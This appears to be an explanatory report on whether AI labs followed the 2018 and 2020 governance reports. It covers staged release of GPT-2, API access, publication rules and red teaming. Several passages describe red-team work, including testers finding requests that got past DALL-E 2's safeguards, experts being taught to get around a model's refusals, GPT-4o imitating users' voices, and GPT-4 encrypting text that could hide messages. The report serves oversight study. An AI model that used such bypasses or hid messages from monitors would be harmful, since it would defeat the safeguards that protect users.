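# Whether AI labs carried out the governance recommendations their own staff coauthored

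## What the 2018 and 2020 reports asked, and of whom

Large groups of academics, policy researchers and AI company employees wrote two reports on how to develop artificial intelligence responsibly, published in February 2018 and April 2020. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) surveyed how criminals, states and others might use AI to harm people, and what could prevent it. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) examined how people outside an AI company can check what it claims about its systems. OpenAI staff coauthored both reports, and Google staff coauthored the 2020 report.

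That advice can now be compared with what OpenAI, Google and its lab DeepMind, and Anthropic did. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and several of the reports' authors have worked there. Neither report was binding on any company, and some of the best-known proposals were for governments or standards bodies to carry out. A fair comparison therefore has to start by checking the wording for who was supposed to do what.

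### The 2018 report

The 2018 report began as a two-day workshop in Oxford on 19 and 20 February 2017, titled "Bad Actor Risks in Artificial Intelligence". Miles Brundage, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Shahar Avin, of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, chaired it. The participant list has 36 names. On the first day, participants heard talks on cybersecurity, AI and robotics, then split into groups to discuss threats and defences. On the second day, a smaller group agreed that the subject needed a research agenda and voted on which countermeasures looked useful and tractable. The meeting ran under Chatham House rules, which let participants repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it, so outsiders cannot tell which measures the company employees favoured.

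Three of the 2018 report's 26 authors listed OpenAI as their employer: Jack Clark, Michael Page and Dario Amodei. No author was listed under Google or DeepMind, but the workshop's participant list includes Victoria Krakovna, Ben Laurie and Jan Leike from DeepMind (Krakovna and Leike with a second affiliation each) and Tim Hwang from Google. The acknowledgements also name Leike and Hwang among those who commented on drafts or discussed related topics. None of this amounts to endorsement, and Brundage and colleagues noted that participants did not necessarily agree with all the findings. DeepMind's later conduct can be compared with the report's advice, but the comparison would not show whether a lab followed recommendations its own staff coauthored.

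The 2018 report defines "malicious use" loosely, as any practice intended to compromise the security of individuals, groups or a society. It covers only technology that existed or was plausible within five years, and it makes four recommendations.

1. Policymakers should collaborate closely with technical researchers to investigate, prevent and mitigate malicious uses.
2. AI researchers and engineers should take seriously that their work is dual-use, meaning that people can put it to good or harmful ends. They should let this influence what they work on, and should contact the relevant parties when they foresee harm.
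3. The field should identify best practices in areas with more experience of dual-use problems, such as computer security, and import them where they fit.
4. The field should bring a wider range of stakeholders and experts into the discussion.

None of these four recommendations mentions a company. The first two respond to a concern raised at the workshop that policymakers who lack technical understanding may write bad rules, and that researchers may avoid the subject for fear of tarnishing their field, losing funding or inviting early regulation. The other two don't specify who should act, and the surrounding text presents them as aims for the AI community in general.

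Most of what a lab could act on sits a level lower, in four "priority areas for further research":

- Learning from cybersecurity. This covers red teaming (a structured effort to find flaws in a system by taking an attacker's point of view), formal verification, confidential reporting of vulnerabilities, forecasting of dangerous capabilities, security tools and secure hardware.
- Exploring different degrees of openness. The ideas here include assessing risks before publishing research, letting customers use a model through a central provider without handing over the technical details, and sharing some results only with trusted organisations.
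- Promoting a culture of responsibility, through education, ethical standards, protection for whistleblowers and better public accounts of what AI research involves.
- Developing technological and policy solutions, among them privacy protection, AI-based defences for public use, monitoring of inputs such as hardware and data, and legislation.

Nearly everything in these areas is phrased as a question. Brundage and colleagues wrote that they wanted to draw attention to possible interventions rather than make "highly specific technical or policy proposals that may not be viable", and that many disagreements remained among the coauthors. The clearest exception is red teaming, whose extensive use they said should be a priority of AI developers, especially in critical systems. Bounties, which a company pays to outsiders who report a defined kind of problem under published rules, appear only in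 an appendix, in a question about whether anyone should expect or encourage AI vendors to offer them for AI-specific exploits.

The 2018 report's tentative wording affects how to score the labs. A company that studied a form of restricted access, decided against it and published its reasons would have done roughly what the report asked, and one that adopted it would have gone further. Near the end, however, the report urged readers to act at once despite its tentative wording, including by experimenting with new openness models where appropriate.

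### The 2020 report

By the time of the second report, Brundage had moved to OpenAI. Work on the report started in earnest with a workshop in San Francisco in April 2019, where 35 people from universities, industry labs and civil society discussed trust in AI development. Reviewers' comments later persuaded the authors that the topic was too broad for their expertise, so they narrowed it to verifiable claims. Specialists drafted the parts they knew best. Outside reviewers read parts of the report, but the whole never went through formal peer review.

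*Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, the 2020 report, started from the fact that more than 80 organisations, including Google, OpenAI and Microsoft, had published AI ethics principles, while outsiders had little means of telling whether any of them followed those principles. The report argued that people trust aircraft because of the technologies, norms, laws and institutions behind airline safety, not because manufacturers advertise how much they care about it. AI had very little comparable infrastructure to support its principles.

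*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* defines a verifiable claim as a falsifiable statement for which evidence and arguments can be brought to bear on whether it is true. The evidence has to make the claim more or less likely, but need not amount to mathematical proof. Two of the paper's examples are promises a developer might make. An inspector could check the promise "We will adhere to the data usage protocols we have specified" against logs and access records, but would have almost no way to start checking a promise to act in line with society's interests. The paper acknowledges that narrow claims are easier to verify, while the public mostly cares about general ones. It adds that a claim can be verifiable even if nobody verifies it.

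The first page of *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) lists 59 authors and their affiliations. Ten list OpenAI as an employer or affiliation, and an eleventh, Jasmine Wang, did part of the work while there. Five were at Google. Sara Hooker was at Google Brain, then one of the company's main AI research groups, and Sarah de Haas, Maritza Johnson, Ben Laurie and Alex Ingerman were at Google Research. One author worked at the chipmaker Intel. Four list the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that brings companies and civil society groups together.

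No author gave DeepMind as an affiliation. Laurie attended the Oxford workshop under DeepMind's name but signed the 2020 report as an employee of Google Research. The announcement by CSER, the Cambridge centre where Avin worked, named Google Brain and OpenAI as the AI companies with staff among the coauthors. The participant list for San Francisco gives names without employers, so it is harder to tell whether DeepMind sent anyone there.

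A company counts here as a coauthoring lab if it was named as an author's employer when the paper appeared. OpenAI qualifies for both reports, and Google qualifies for the 2020 report through Google Brain and Google Research. DeepMind qualifies for neither, though its staff coauthored a related paper in 2023. Anthropic did not exist when either report appeared. The two reports serve as an outside standard for DeepMind and Anthropic.

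### Ten recommendations and their addressees

The 2020 report is much more direct than the 2018 report. Each of its ten recommendations identifies who should act (the "addressee") and what they should do.

| No. | Mechanism | What the addressee should do | Addressee | Where the duty lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Third-party auditing: an independent body checks a developer's conduct or claims against a standard | Create a task force to research how to conduct and fund audits | A coalition of stakeholders | Shared |
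| 2 | Red teaming | Run exercises on its own systems; share best practices and tools | Organisations developing AI | Developers alone |
| 3 | Bias and safety bounties | Pilot them | AI developers | Developers alone |
| 4 | Incident sharing: an incident is undesired or unexpected behaviour by an AI system that causes or could cause harm | Share more information, including through collaborative channels | AI developers | Developers alone |
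| 5 | Audit trails: traceable logs of a system's operation, and potentially of its design and testing | Develop requirements for safety-critical applications | Standards bodies, working with academia and industry | Elsewhere |
| 6 | Interpretability: research into how and why a model produces its outputs | Support research, with a focus on risk assessment and auditing | Organisations developing AI, and funding bodies | Shared |
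| 7 | Privacy-preserving machine learning: techniques that protect training data and models from exposure | Develop, share and use suites of tools that include measures of performance against common standards | AI developers | Developers alone |
| 8 | Secure hardware | Develop security features for AI chips, or otherwise establish best practices for using secure hardware | Industry and academia together | Shared |
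| 9 | Compute measurement: compute is the computing power used to train or run a model | Estimate one project's compute in great detail; report on the potential for wider use of the method | One or more AI labs | Developers alone |
| 10 | Compute for academia | Substantially increase funding | Government funding bodies | Elsewhere |

Five of the ten recommendations are addressed to developers or labs alone, and three to industry together with other parties. In the remaining two, standards bodies would lead the work on audit trails with support from industry, and governments would fund computing for academics.

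The 2020 report gave reasons for looking beyond the labs. Someone has to pay for audits, whether the audited company, the larger firms or taxpayers, and in 2020 there were no established techniques for auditing AI. For audit trails, the report cited as a model IEC 61508, a functional safety standard that many industries, including nuclear power, require. AI had no equivalent. Companies already gave academic researchers some computing power, but such programmes grow and shrink with a company's commercial fortunes, so the report did not consider them dependable in the long term. The computing power was meant to let people with no financial stake check industry's claims.

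*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* uses "AI developer" for any individual or organisation that researches, designs, tests, deploys or monitors AI, including those in universities and governments, though it pays particular attention to technology companies. A university team could therefore technically satisfy the third recommendation by piloting a bounty, but that would not show whether OpenAI or Google had acted on it.

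Several recommendations in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) ask for less than the names of the mechanisms suggest. On third-party auditing, the report recommends a task force to research options, not that labs submit to audits. On incidents, it asks for "more information" but sets no baseline, so a fairly small increase would be enough. A single lab could meet the compute recommendation with one careful study of one project, and the report expressly does not call for all developers to report compute comprehensively. The red teaming recommendation is more demanding, since it asks companies both to run exercises and to share their tools. Running the exercises benefits the company that runs them, whereas sharing the tools also benefits its competitors, so there is no reason to expect companies to be equally willing to do both.

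The coauthors' institutions publicised the list with small differences in wording. CSER's announcement recommended compute funding for "academia and civil society", while the report recommended it only for academia. The report's own text is the fairer basis for judging whether anyone carried out the recommendations.

Some of the 2018 ideas reappear in this table in firmer form. Secure hardware went from a research question to a recommendation, and bounties went from a question in an appendix to something developers should try. Restricted access to models and whistleblower protection, also raised in 2018, are not among the ten recommendations, although the 2020 report describes safe channels for employees' concerns as a foundation for verifying claims. The looser 2018 wording is the only standard available on those two subjects.

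### What a signature committed a company to

The list was not a set of promises by the companies on the first page. A footnote on that page states that, except for the primary authors, inclusion as an author does not imply endorsement of every aspect of the report. The appendix on the writing process adds that, with so many contributors, it was difficult to ensure that they all fully supported all of the content.

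The exception covers the five primary authors, Brundage, Avin, Wang, Haydn Belfield and Gretchen Krueger, who can be presumed to endorse the whole text. Brundage and Krueger were at OpenAI, and Wang had been there for part of the work. None of the five was at Google, and a Google researcher who contributed to the pages on privacy tools may have had no view on bounties. Even a primary author's endorsement is personal, and listing an employer under the title does not commit that employer's budget.

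In its own post on the report in April 2020, OpenAI reprinted the ten recommendations and wrote that it would be "looking to adopt several of these mechanisms in the future". This is better evidence of the company's intent than any number of signatures on the report, because OpenAI was speaking for itself. But the commitment is weak, and it hardly counts as a verifiable claim by the report's own definition, because OpenAI named no mechanism, gave no number beyond "several" and set no date. Without a date, OpenAI could have adopted nothing by 2025 and still not have clearly broken the commitment. At most, the statement shows that OpenAI invited a comparison between the recommendations and its later conduct, and that adopting only one or two of the ten would fall short of what a reader in 2020 would have expected.

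### How the verdicts work

Each recommendation gets one of five verdicts. They concern what the labs did, and leave aside whether a report caused them to do it.

| Verdict | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Done as asked | A public, dated record that a lab carried out every part of the recommendation |
| Done in part | The same kind of record, but for some parts only or for a narrower version |
| Done by others | A record that the thing exists, but that a government, standards body, non-profit or other outsider brought it about |
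| Not done | No trace of the action in a place where it would have had to be visible, or a lab's own statement that it has not acted |
| Cannot be told | No adequate record either way, for an action that a lab could have taken in private |

"Done by others" includes recommendations that were addressed to outsiders in the first place. If governments fund academic computing, for example, they have done what was asked of them, but the labs get no credit for it. A verdict of "not done" on that recommendation likewise doesn't count against OpenAI. Where the companies differ, the verdict has to name them.

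A company's own account is good evidence for things outsiders can check, such as a published tool or an open programme, but weaker evidence for its internal practices. A lab's statement that it tested a model thoroughly itself needs verification, so a verdict that rests on such a statement alone is less certain. All verdicts describe the position at the end of 2025. Changes in 2026 are dated and do not alter the verdicts.

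The third recommendation asks AI developers to "pilot" bias and safety bounties, so one trial programme on one model for a few weeks would be enough. To count as a bounty, the programme must be open to people outside the company, pay them, and have published rules that define what they are looking for. A feedback button does not meet these conditions. An ordinary software bug bounty that pays for reports of security flaws, such as a leaky login page, does not qualify either, because the recommendation concerns bias and safety problems in the AI system itself.

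"Toward Trustworthy AI Development" also lists issues to address when setting up a bounty programme: how much to pay for problems of different severity, how to solicit and judge submissions, how to disclose findings promptly, how people should report problems in deployed systems, how to handle and fix those problems, and how to avoid perverse incentives. These issues help show how serious a pilot was, but a programme did not have to address them to count as a pilot. The report also allows that a developer might reasonably pay for the discovery of a problem it has no ready way to fix, since accurate documentation is itself useful to users.

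A company that ran a public trial covering both bias and safety would therefore have done as asked. One that paid people to find safety problems but not bias would have done so in part, as would one that ran an invitation-only programme, because the recommendation was specifically for public ones. If a non-profit funded and ran the contest without the developer, the verdict would be "done by others". A lack of public evidence would count against the company more here than it would for internal red teaming, because a public bounty has to be advertised to attract anyone. A lab with no such programme on record by the end of 2025 would get "not done", even though a small private trial might have escaped notice.

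## Staged release and restricted access to models

Only the 2018 report gives advice on how much of a new AI system its developers should publish. At the time, machine learning researchers shared most of their work online, often with source code. Brundage and colleagues saw clear benefits in this, because it let researchers build on each other's results. But they also asked whether researchers should sometimes delay or withhold a result for security reasons, because sharing it gave the same tools to people who meant harm.

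After assessing the risks of a result, researchers could publish a vague description, pseudocode, source code, or a trained model with instructions. The less they share, the more skill and computing power others need to reproduce the result, which slows legitimate researchers as well as criminals.

Under central access, the provider keeps the code and can limit how fast anyone uses the model, forbid malicious use in its terms of service, and take legal action against customers who break them. Brundage and colleagues also listed drawbacks. An attacker might be able to copy a model by querying it many times, and well-intentioned researchers would be unable to study its inner workings. Power would also become concentrated in a few companies, which some participants in the Oxford workshop considered the biggest threat from AI.

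For especially hazardous capabilities, such as those suited to automated hacking, the report raised the possibility of sharing them only with a group of selected organisations. Members might need to have established security routines or accept random inspections by other members or an agreed third party. If their joint analysis found no harm in wider release, the developer would publish.

Brundage and colleagues added the condition that concerns about misuse "should not be used as an excuse to reduce openness" more than necessary, for example "when the real motivation is about corporate competitiveness". They wrote that anyone who adopted new publication practices from other fields "should state their reasons publicly" so that others could evaluate them. It is much easier to check whether a company restricted access than whether it met this condition, because a restricted model looks the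 same from outside whatever the company's motive.

### GPT-2 as the first test

OpenAI tried out these ideas a year later with GPT-2, a language model trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. The full version had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. In February 2019, OpenAI announced in *Better language models and their implications* that it would publish only a much smaller version, along with a technical paper and the code for generating text. It withheld the full model, the training code and the dataset. Brundage, Clark and Amodei, who had coauthored the 2018 report, were among the announcement's seven authors.

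In the post, OpenAI explained that people could use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others, or automate spam, phishing and abusive posts. OpenAI called its decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. It acknowledged that some other researchers could reproduce the model, but hoped the delay would give the AI community time to discuss the implications. It promised to discuss the strategy publicly again in six months.

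The February post did not include a schedule for further releases. In May, OpenAI announced a plan to publish successively larger versions, which MIT Technology Review described as a revision of OpenAI's original stance. OpenAI released the full model in November 2019.

| Month in 2019 | Largest public version | Share of full size | What else OpenAI released or shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | 8% | Technical paper and code for generating text |
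| May | 355 million | 23% | Samples of output from all four sizes; access to the two larger models for selected partners |
| August | 774 million | 50% | Report on the experience so far; a standard legal agreement for sharing models |
| November | 1.5 billion | 100% | Code, and a model for detecting GPT-2's output |

(OpenAI's early posts gave the two smallest sizes as 117 million and 345 million.)

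OpenAI worked with four research organisations on the larger versions of GPT-2. Researchers at Cornell University studied how easily people believe machine-written news. In one group of readers, 72% judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from the *New York Times*. A person had selected some of the GPT-2 samples to imitate a disinformation campaign, so the 72% does not measure what the model could do unaided. The University of Oregon developed tests for bias, and the University of Texas at Austin studied whether statistical methods could still detect text from GPT-2 after the model had been trained further on a specialised subject.

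To study use by extremists, the Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism trained GPT-2 further on material from four ideological positions, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. In November, OpenAI reported the centre's finding that the resulting models could produce synthetic propaganda. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of text from the largest model. The company had estimated in August that a detector would need to be at least 99.9% accurate in real use.

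OpenAI released the full model despite these findings, which could have supported withholding it. It did so partly because people in Cornell's surveys found the model's text only slightly more credible than that of the 774-million-parameter version (6.91 against 6.72 on a ten-point scale). The company had also seen no strong evidence of misuse, though it acknowledged it could not know about every threat.

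The credibility argument compares each new model with the one already public, so every release makes the next one easier to justify. A developer could end up releasing a much riskier model than it started with through many small steps, none of which looked dangerous. The lack of visible misuse is also hard to interpret, because it could mean that staged release worked or that the model was never very dangerous.

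By November, withholding the full GPT-2 model offered little protection. OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated it, and other organisations had released larger language models since August. OpenAI said it had kept to its staged release schedule to give the field a complete test case.

### What researchers objected to

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, criticised how OpenAI handled the February announcement but took no position on whether it was right to withhold the model. EFF employed Peter Eckersley, who coauthored the 2018 report, when that report appeared. OpenAI had let a few journalists use the full model before the announcement but had not offered it to academics, and some of the resulting headlines were alarming. OpenAI's published risk analysis was a bullet-point list, which EFF did not consider rigorous. This objection is directly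 relevant to the 2018 condition because OpenAI had stated its reasons but given outsiders little information to evaluate them.

EFF also objected to the phrase "responsible disclosure", which OpenAI had borrowed from computer security. In that field, a researcher who finds a flaw tells the software's maker, waits for a repair, and then publishes. With GPT-2, no single company could repair society's vulnerability to fake text, and OpenAI had set no date for full release. EFF asked OpenAI to offer the full model to academic researchers and to consult more widely before making such decisions. The partnerships later in 2019 partly met these requests, but only for researchers OpenAI accepted as partners.

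Hugh Zhang, an editor at the online magazine The Gradient, objected to withholding the model. In *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019), he distinguished physically destructive technologies, which governments may have to restrict, from deceptive ones, which lose much of their power once people know about them. His main example was Photoshop. It makes photos easy to edit, but most people know that a photo may be fake. Zhang also thought GPT-2's published samples were too incoherent for direct misuse. He later added a correction saying that the unselected samples were closer in quality to the selected ones than he had first said. He would accept a short delay if OpenAI committed to a release date.

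The Gradient also published a reply, *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, which argued that the Photoshop comparison understated the danger because faking media had never been so easy and people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth. Cornell's results partly support this, since many readers believed GPT-2's articles, but they do not show whether readers would have become more sceptical as such text became common.

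*Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019) estimated that training a model similar to GPT-2 would cost about $50,000 over a month, or perhaps twice that with trial and error. Many companies and governments could afford this, so withholding GPT-2 could at best delay them and keep the model from people with less money or skill. OpenAI claimed roughly this benefit at the time.

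The GPT-2 release therefore meets the 2018 condition fairly well. OpenAI stated its reasons, revisited them in August as promised, and published the full model within nine months. Protecting a commercial advantage was probably not its real aim, since it gave the model away.

Several other developers took a similar approach. Hugging Face, a language software company, and a team from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington each decided against releasing a large model. In August 2019 OpenAI predicted that staged release and sharing with partners would become "a key foundation of responsible publication in AI".

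### From staged release to permanent central access

OpenAI did not take that approach with GPT-3, its next large language model. In June 2020 it began offering access through an API (application programming interface), which lets a customer's software send text to a model on OpenAI's servers and receive the output. OpenAI explained in its announcement that sales would help pay for research and that the models were too large for most others to run. An API also made it easier to respond to misuse, it said, because OpenAI could change or withdraw a customer's access, but nobody can recall a model's weights (the learned parameter values) once they are public.

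This was almost exactly the central access model from the 2018 report. The safety argument for it is sound but limited. In 2022, Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion on its own servers, planning to release the weights later. According to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted release, and the company lost control over the timing.

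But keeping a model behind a paid service also protects the lab's revenue. A commentary in Reboot, an online publication about technology, noted that OpenAI had cited safety for restricting GPT-3 in this way, and that the restriction had also proved lucrative. The restriction left the study of how such models work to a small circle around OpenAI, since outsiders could see only the model's most likely predictions. OpenAI had given up control of GPT-2 after nine months, but it planned no end to the restriction on GPT-3, and its commercial interest gave it a reason to continue however the risk changed.

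OpenAI published test results in its GPT-4 technical report of March 2023 but withheld the model's size and design, the hardware, the training method, how it had built the dataset, and the amount of compute. It cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". It also said it planned to share further details with third parties who could advise it on how to weigh these considerations against the scientific value of openness.

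Read literally, the 2018 condition warns against using safety as an excuse for commercial secrecy. OpenAI did not break it by withholding details about GPT-4, because it admitted the commercial motive. However, it did not say which details it was withholding for which reason. Some might help a rival build a similar model without helping a criminal misuse GPT-4, and others might do the reverse. Companies were asked to state their reasons so that outsiders could judge whether safety required any of the secrecy, but OpenAI's explanation was not detailed enough for them to do so.

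### The 2025 dispute over GPT-2

In March 2025, OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* gave a new account of the company's GPT-2 decision. OpenAI said it had once expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with broad human-level abilities, to arrive in a sudden leap. On that view, it made sense to treat existing systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power", and OpenAI cited its initial refusal to release GPT-2 as an example. It now expected gradual progress and favoured "iterative deployment", which means releasing systems and learning from how people use them.

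Brundage, who had left OpenAI by then, publicly accused the company of "rewriting history" (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*). He argued that the GPT-2 release had been an early form of iterative deployment, since OpenAI had released the model in steps and shared what it learned at each one. In his view, this approach had not depended on expecting a sudden leap to AGI. He also worried that, in its new account, OpenAI treated caution as alarmism unless someone could prove that danger was imminent.

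OpenAI's posts from 2019 mostly support Brundage. The concerns OpenAI raised in them were fake news, spam and impersonation, not a sudden arrival of AGI. In May 2019 it wrote that staged release would give people time to assess the models and discuss their effects on society, which is close to what it said about iterative deployment in 2025. OpenAI's 2025 account fits the February 2019 announcement better than what followed, because in February OpenAI had not yet announced any further stages. Brundage was defending his own work, but anyone can check his argument against the posts.

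In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, its first language models with public weights since GPT-2, but kept its strongest models behind the API. In March it had said that decisions to share weights should take into account how a malicious person might modify the model. Before the release, it trained versions of the larger model to be as dangerous as it could make them in biology and cybersecurity, and concluded that they stayed below its threshold for high risk. This testing is close to the risk assessment that the 2018 report described.

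### DeepMind's publication rules

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that DeepMind had made it harder for its scientists to publish. Seven current and former DeepMind scientists told the newspaper about stricter vetting and more bureaucracy, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). According to a summary of the story, *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025), researchers now needed several approvals, and certain papers faced a six-month embargo.

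DeepMind's review before publication and six-month delay closely resemble the 2018 proposals, but their reported purpose was to protect Google's competitive position. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* relayed claims that DeepMind had held back work showing that Google's models performed worse than others, and work exposing weaknesses in OpenAI's models. If the claims are accurate, the rules kept back information that would have helped outsiders judge the systems' safety.

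The evidence is weaker than for OpenAI because all three articles relay one newspaper's interviews. The claims do not show that DeepMind used safety as an excuse, since the scientists described a commercial motive. The restrictions may also have hurt the lab. Fortune (2026) reported that DeepMind was adding about two researchers and advanced engineers for each one who left, down from roughly 12, and that analysts at Zeki, the source of the figures, thought the publication rules might have made the lab less attractive. The timing is consistent with that explanation but does not establish it.

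### Restricted cyber access in 2026

In 2026 two companies began restricting access to models because of their cybersecurity capabilities. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April but gave access only to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and fix flaws in important software before attackers found them.

OpenAI took a different approach with GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, releasing a public version that refuses advanced cybersecurity requests. Axios reported that month that only a small group of testers would get the full cyber capabilities, and OpenAI planned to widen access through its Daybreak programme. OpenAI had already raised the possibility of limiting riskier models to trusted users in its March 2025 post.

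Both arrangements come close to the selective sharing in the 2018 report, which used automated hacking as its example. They also fit the computer-security analogy much better than GPT-2 did. EFF objected in 2019 that nobody could "patch" society against fake text, but software companies can fix flaws in their own code. Giving them a capable model before attackers have one can therefore reduce the harm from a later public release.

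The main difference is who makes the decisions. Brundage and colleagues imagined a group with agreed criteria, whose members might inspect one another or be inspected by a third party they all trusted. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each ran the programme for its own models and decided whom to admit, as OpenAI had done when it picked its GPT-2 partners. A company is well placed to judge what its model can do, but it has reasons to favour customers and avoid critics.

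*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposed that a neutral "staged release board" decide who gets early access, partly because outside testers might otherwise fear losing access if they published unflattering results. The same concern applies to companies and researchers who depend on Anthropic or OpenAI for a restricted model. However, a board would need enough technical knowledge to make these decisions, and would need to make them while early access was still useful.

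### Verdicts on the practice and the condition

The 2018 report recommended that the AI community explore restricted access and, where appropriate, experiment with it. **OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all did what it recommended.** OpenAI has the fullest record, since it tried staged release and sharing with partners in 2019 and central access from 2020. Google and Anthropic were both selling central access to their main models by the end of 2025.

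**OpenAI partly met the condition, and it is unclear whether Google and Anthropic did.** OpenAI explained its GPT-2 decision well and admitted its commercial motive for secrecy about GPT-4, but it never separated that motive from safety in enough detail for outsiders to evaluate. Reports about Google DeepMind suggest commercial secrecy, but they rely on unnamed scientists and do not show that the lab used concerns about misuse as a pretext. Anthropic's restrictions up to the end of 2025 served both safety and its business, and the public record does not show how much weight the company gave each.

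## Red teaming inside and outside the labs

To decide sensibly how widely to release a model, a developer needs to know what people could do with it. Both reports recommended red teaming to find out. The practice is well established in computer security, and participants in the Oxford workshop thought it clear that AI developers should adopt it. Brundage and colleagues wanted developers to fix the weaknesses they found. They left open who should run the exercises, whether AI systems have too many weak points for testers to find most of the serious ones, and how to share the lessons without teaching criminals.

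By 2020 a growing number of industry labs had red teams, but *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* described their methods as immature and noted that few developers had expertise in attacks on machine learning. The report recommended that developers run red-teaming exercises and share their methods. It also suggested experimenting with a community of red-teaming professionals from different organisations, focused on one type of AI system that several companies build. Members could publish best practices, study cases together and share the cost, so that smaller developers could afford tests of similar quality. The report identified trade secrets as a likely obstacle. It also warned that if everyone tested in the same way, they could all miss the same problems and feel safer than they were.

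### OpenAI's exercises from DALL-E 2 to GPT-4o

*OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) says OpenAI began using outside red teams with DALL-E 2, an image generator it launched in 2022. The company had made preliminary risk assessments for the earlier GPT-3 and Codex, a code-writing model. In 2021 Agarwal, who worked on OpenAI's policy team, acknowledged to Vox that scholars had been checking GPT-3 for bias while customers were already using it. She said this might have to change for future models.

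In February 2022, before launching DALL-E 2, OpenAI invited 23 outside researchers to look for flaws in it, as Vox reported in *A new AI draws delightful and not-so-delightful images* (2022). One of their main suggestions was to let only trusted users in at first. OpenAI took this advice and gave access to about 400 people, including employees, board members, academics and artists, for non-commercial use only. The testers also found a type of request that got past the safeguards against sexually explicit images, and OpenAI strengthened those safeguards before deployment.

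Bias was harder to fix. OpenAI tried removing sexual images from DALL-E 2's training data because they disproportionately harm women, but the model then produced fewer images of women overall. The company's published document on the model's risks includes examples of the gender and racial bias that remained.

OpenAI began recruiting experts to test GPT-4 in August 2022, the month it finished training, and released the model in March 2023. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, the company's published account of the model's tests, risks and safeguards, puts the number of experts at more than 50, in fields such as chemistry, nuclear risk, cybersecurity, law and education. *What is Red Teaming?* (2023), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Microsoft, puts it at 41. The two figures may count different groups.

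The experts used precursors of the public GPT-4, both early versions and later ones with unfinished safeguards. OpenAI tested the release version internally on 10 March 2023, four days before launch, after testing several similar versions. The company said it had reduced many of the risks the experts identified, but that many remained. It also acknowledged that most of the experts had advanced education or industry experience and ties to English-speaking Western countries, which probably influenced what risks they looked for and how they judged them.

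OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes the testing in more detail. GPT-4o can hold spoken conversations, so OpenAI recruited more than 100 testers from 29 countries who spoke 45 languages between them. Ten tested early checkpoints, which are versions saved partway through development. Thirty then tested versions with the first safeguards, 65 tested more mature versions, and 65 tested the final candidates through the iPhone app. These groups total 170, so some people presumably took part more than once.

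During testing, GPT-4o occasionally began imitating the user's voice, an ability that could help fraudsters impersonate people. OpenAI limited the model to preset voices and added a detector that cuts off the conversation if the voice changes. In the company's own tests, the detector caught every meaningful deviation. But the model could still produce imitations, and OpenAI warned that the detector might cut off legitimate conversations in languages other than English.

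| | DALL-E 2 | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside testers | 23 | More than 50, or 41 by the Forum's count | More than 100 |
| Testing period | From February 2022 | From August 2022 | Early March to late June 2024 |
| Versions tested | A version from before the launch | Early versions and precursors of the released model | Early checkpoints through to final candidates |
| Examples of changes | Access for trusted users only; stronger safeguards against explicit images | Training to refuse more harmful requests; monitoring for misuse | Preset voices; a detector for other voices |
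| Problems OpenAI acknowledged | Gender and racial bias | Biased and unreliable answers, among "many risks" | Occasional voice imitation; possible wrongful blocking outside English |

OpenAI disclosed more about GPT-4o's testers than about GPT-4's, but it launched the model's text and image features in May 2024, before outside testing ended in late June. Those tests mainly covered the new voice mode, which reached its first users later in the summer. Outside testing of the API version was still under way when OpenAI published the system card in August.

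### The dispute over testing time

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had cut the time it gave staff and outside groups to test its models, in some cases from months to days. OpenAI replied that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating them.

The system cards for GPT-4 and GPT-4o are of limited help in judging this dispute because OpenAI did not publish how many hours the testers worked. Outside testing of GPT-4 could have lasted up to seven months, and testing of GPT-4o lasted nearly four, but a campaign that lasts months can involve less work than one that lasts two weeks. If OpenAI published tester-hours for each version of a model, outsiders could see whether it had reduced the amount of testing work or only the calendar time.

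OpenAI's reply is reasonable for problems it already knows about. Once human testers have found a weakness, the company can turn their examples into an automated test and easily run it on every later version. OpenAI did this with the image generator DALL-E 3, using GPT-4 to write many more requests like the testers' and to check that the system refused or rewrote the forbidden ones.

Automated tests are a less convincing replacement for human testers when a model can do something new. Ahmad and colleagues wrote that outside testers are particularly valuable then, because nobody yet knows what a good automated test should measure. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* had recommended red teaming to uncover such "unknown unknowns". OpenAI, for example, built tests of whether one model could read what another had concealed only after its testers discovered that GPT-4 could encrypt and decrypt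 text. A developer that gives people only a few days with a new model may therefore miss the most important risks, even if the model does well on all existing tests.

### How Anthropic and DeepMind tested their models

Anthropic described a narrower exercise to the Frontier Model Forum, which tested whether its model could help someone cause biological harm. Over six months in 2023, the company spent more than 150 hours working with biosecurity experts. Together they first defined the most worrying scenarios, the obstacles a malicious person would face, and tasks to test whether the model could help overcome them. The experts then questioned the model through a secure interface without the monitoring applied to ordinary customers, and Anthropic taught them how to get around the model's refusals.

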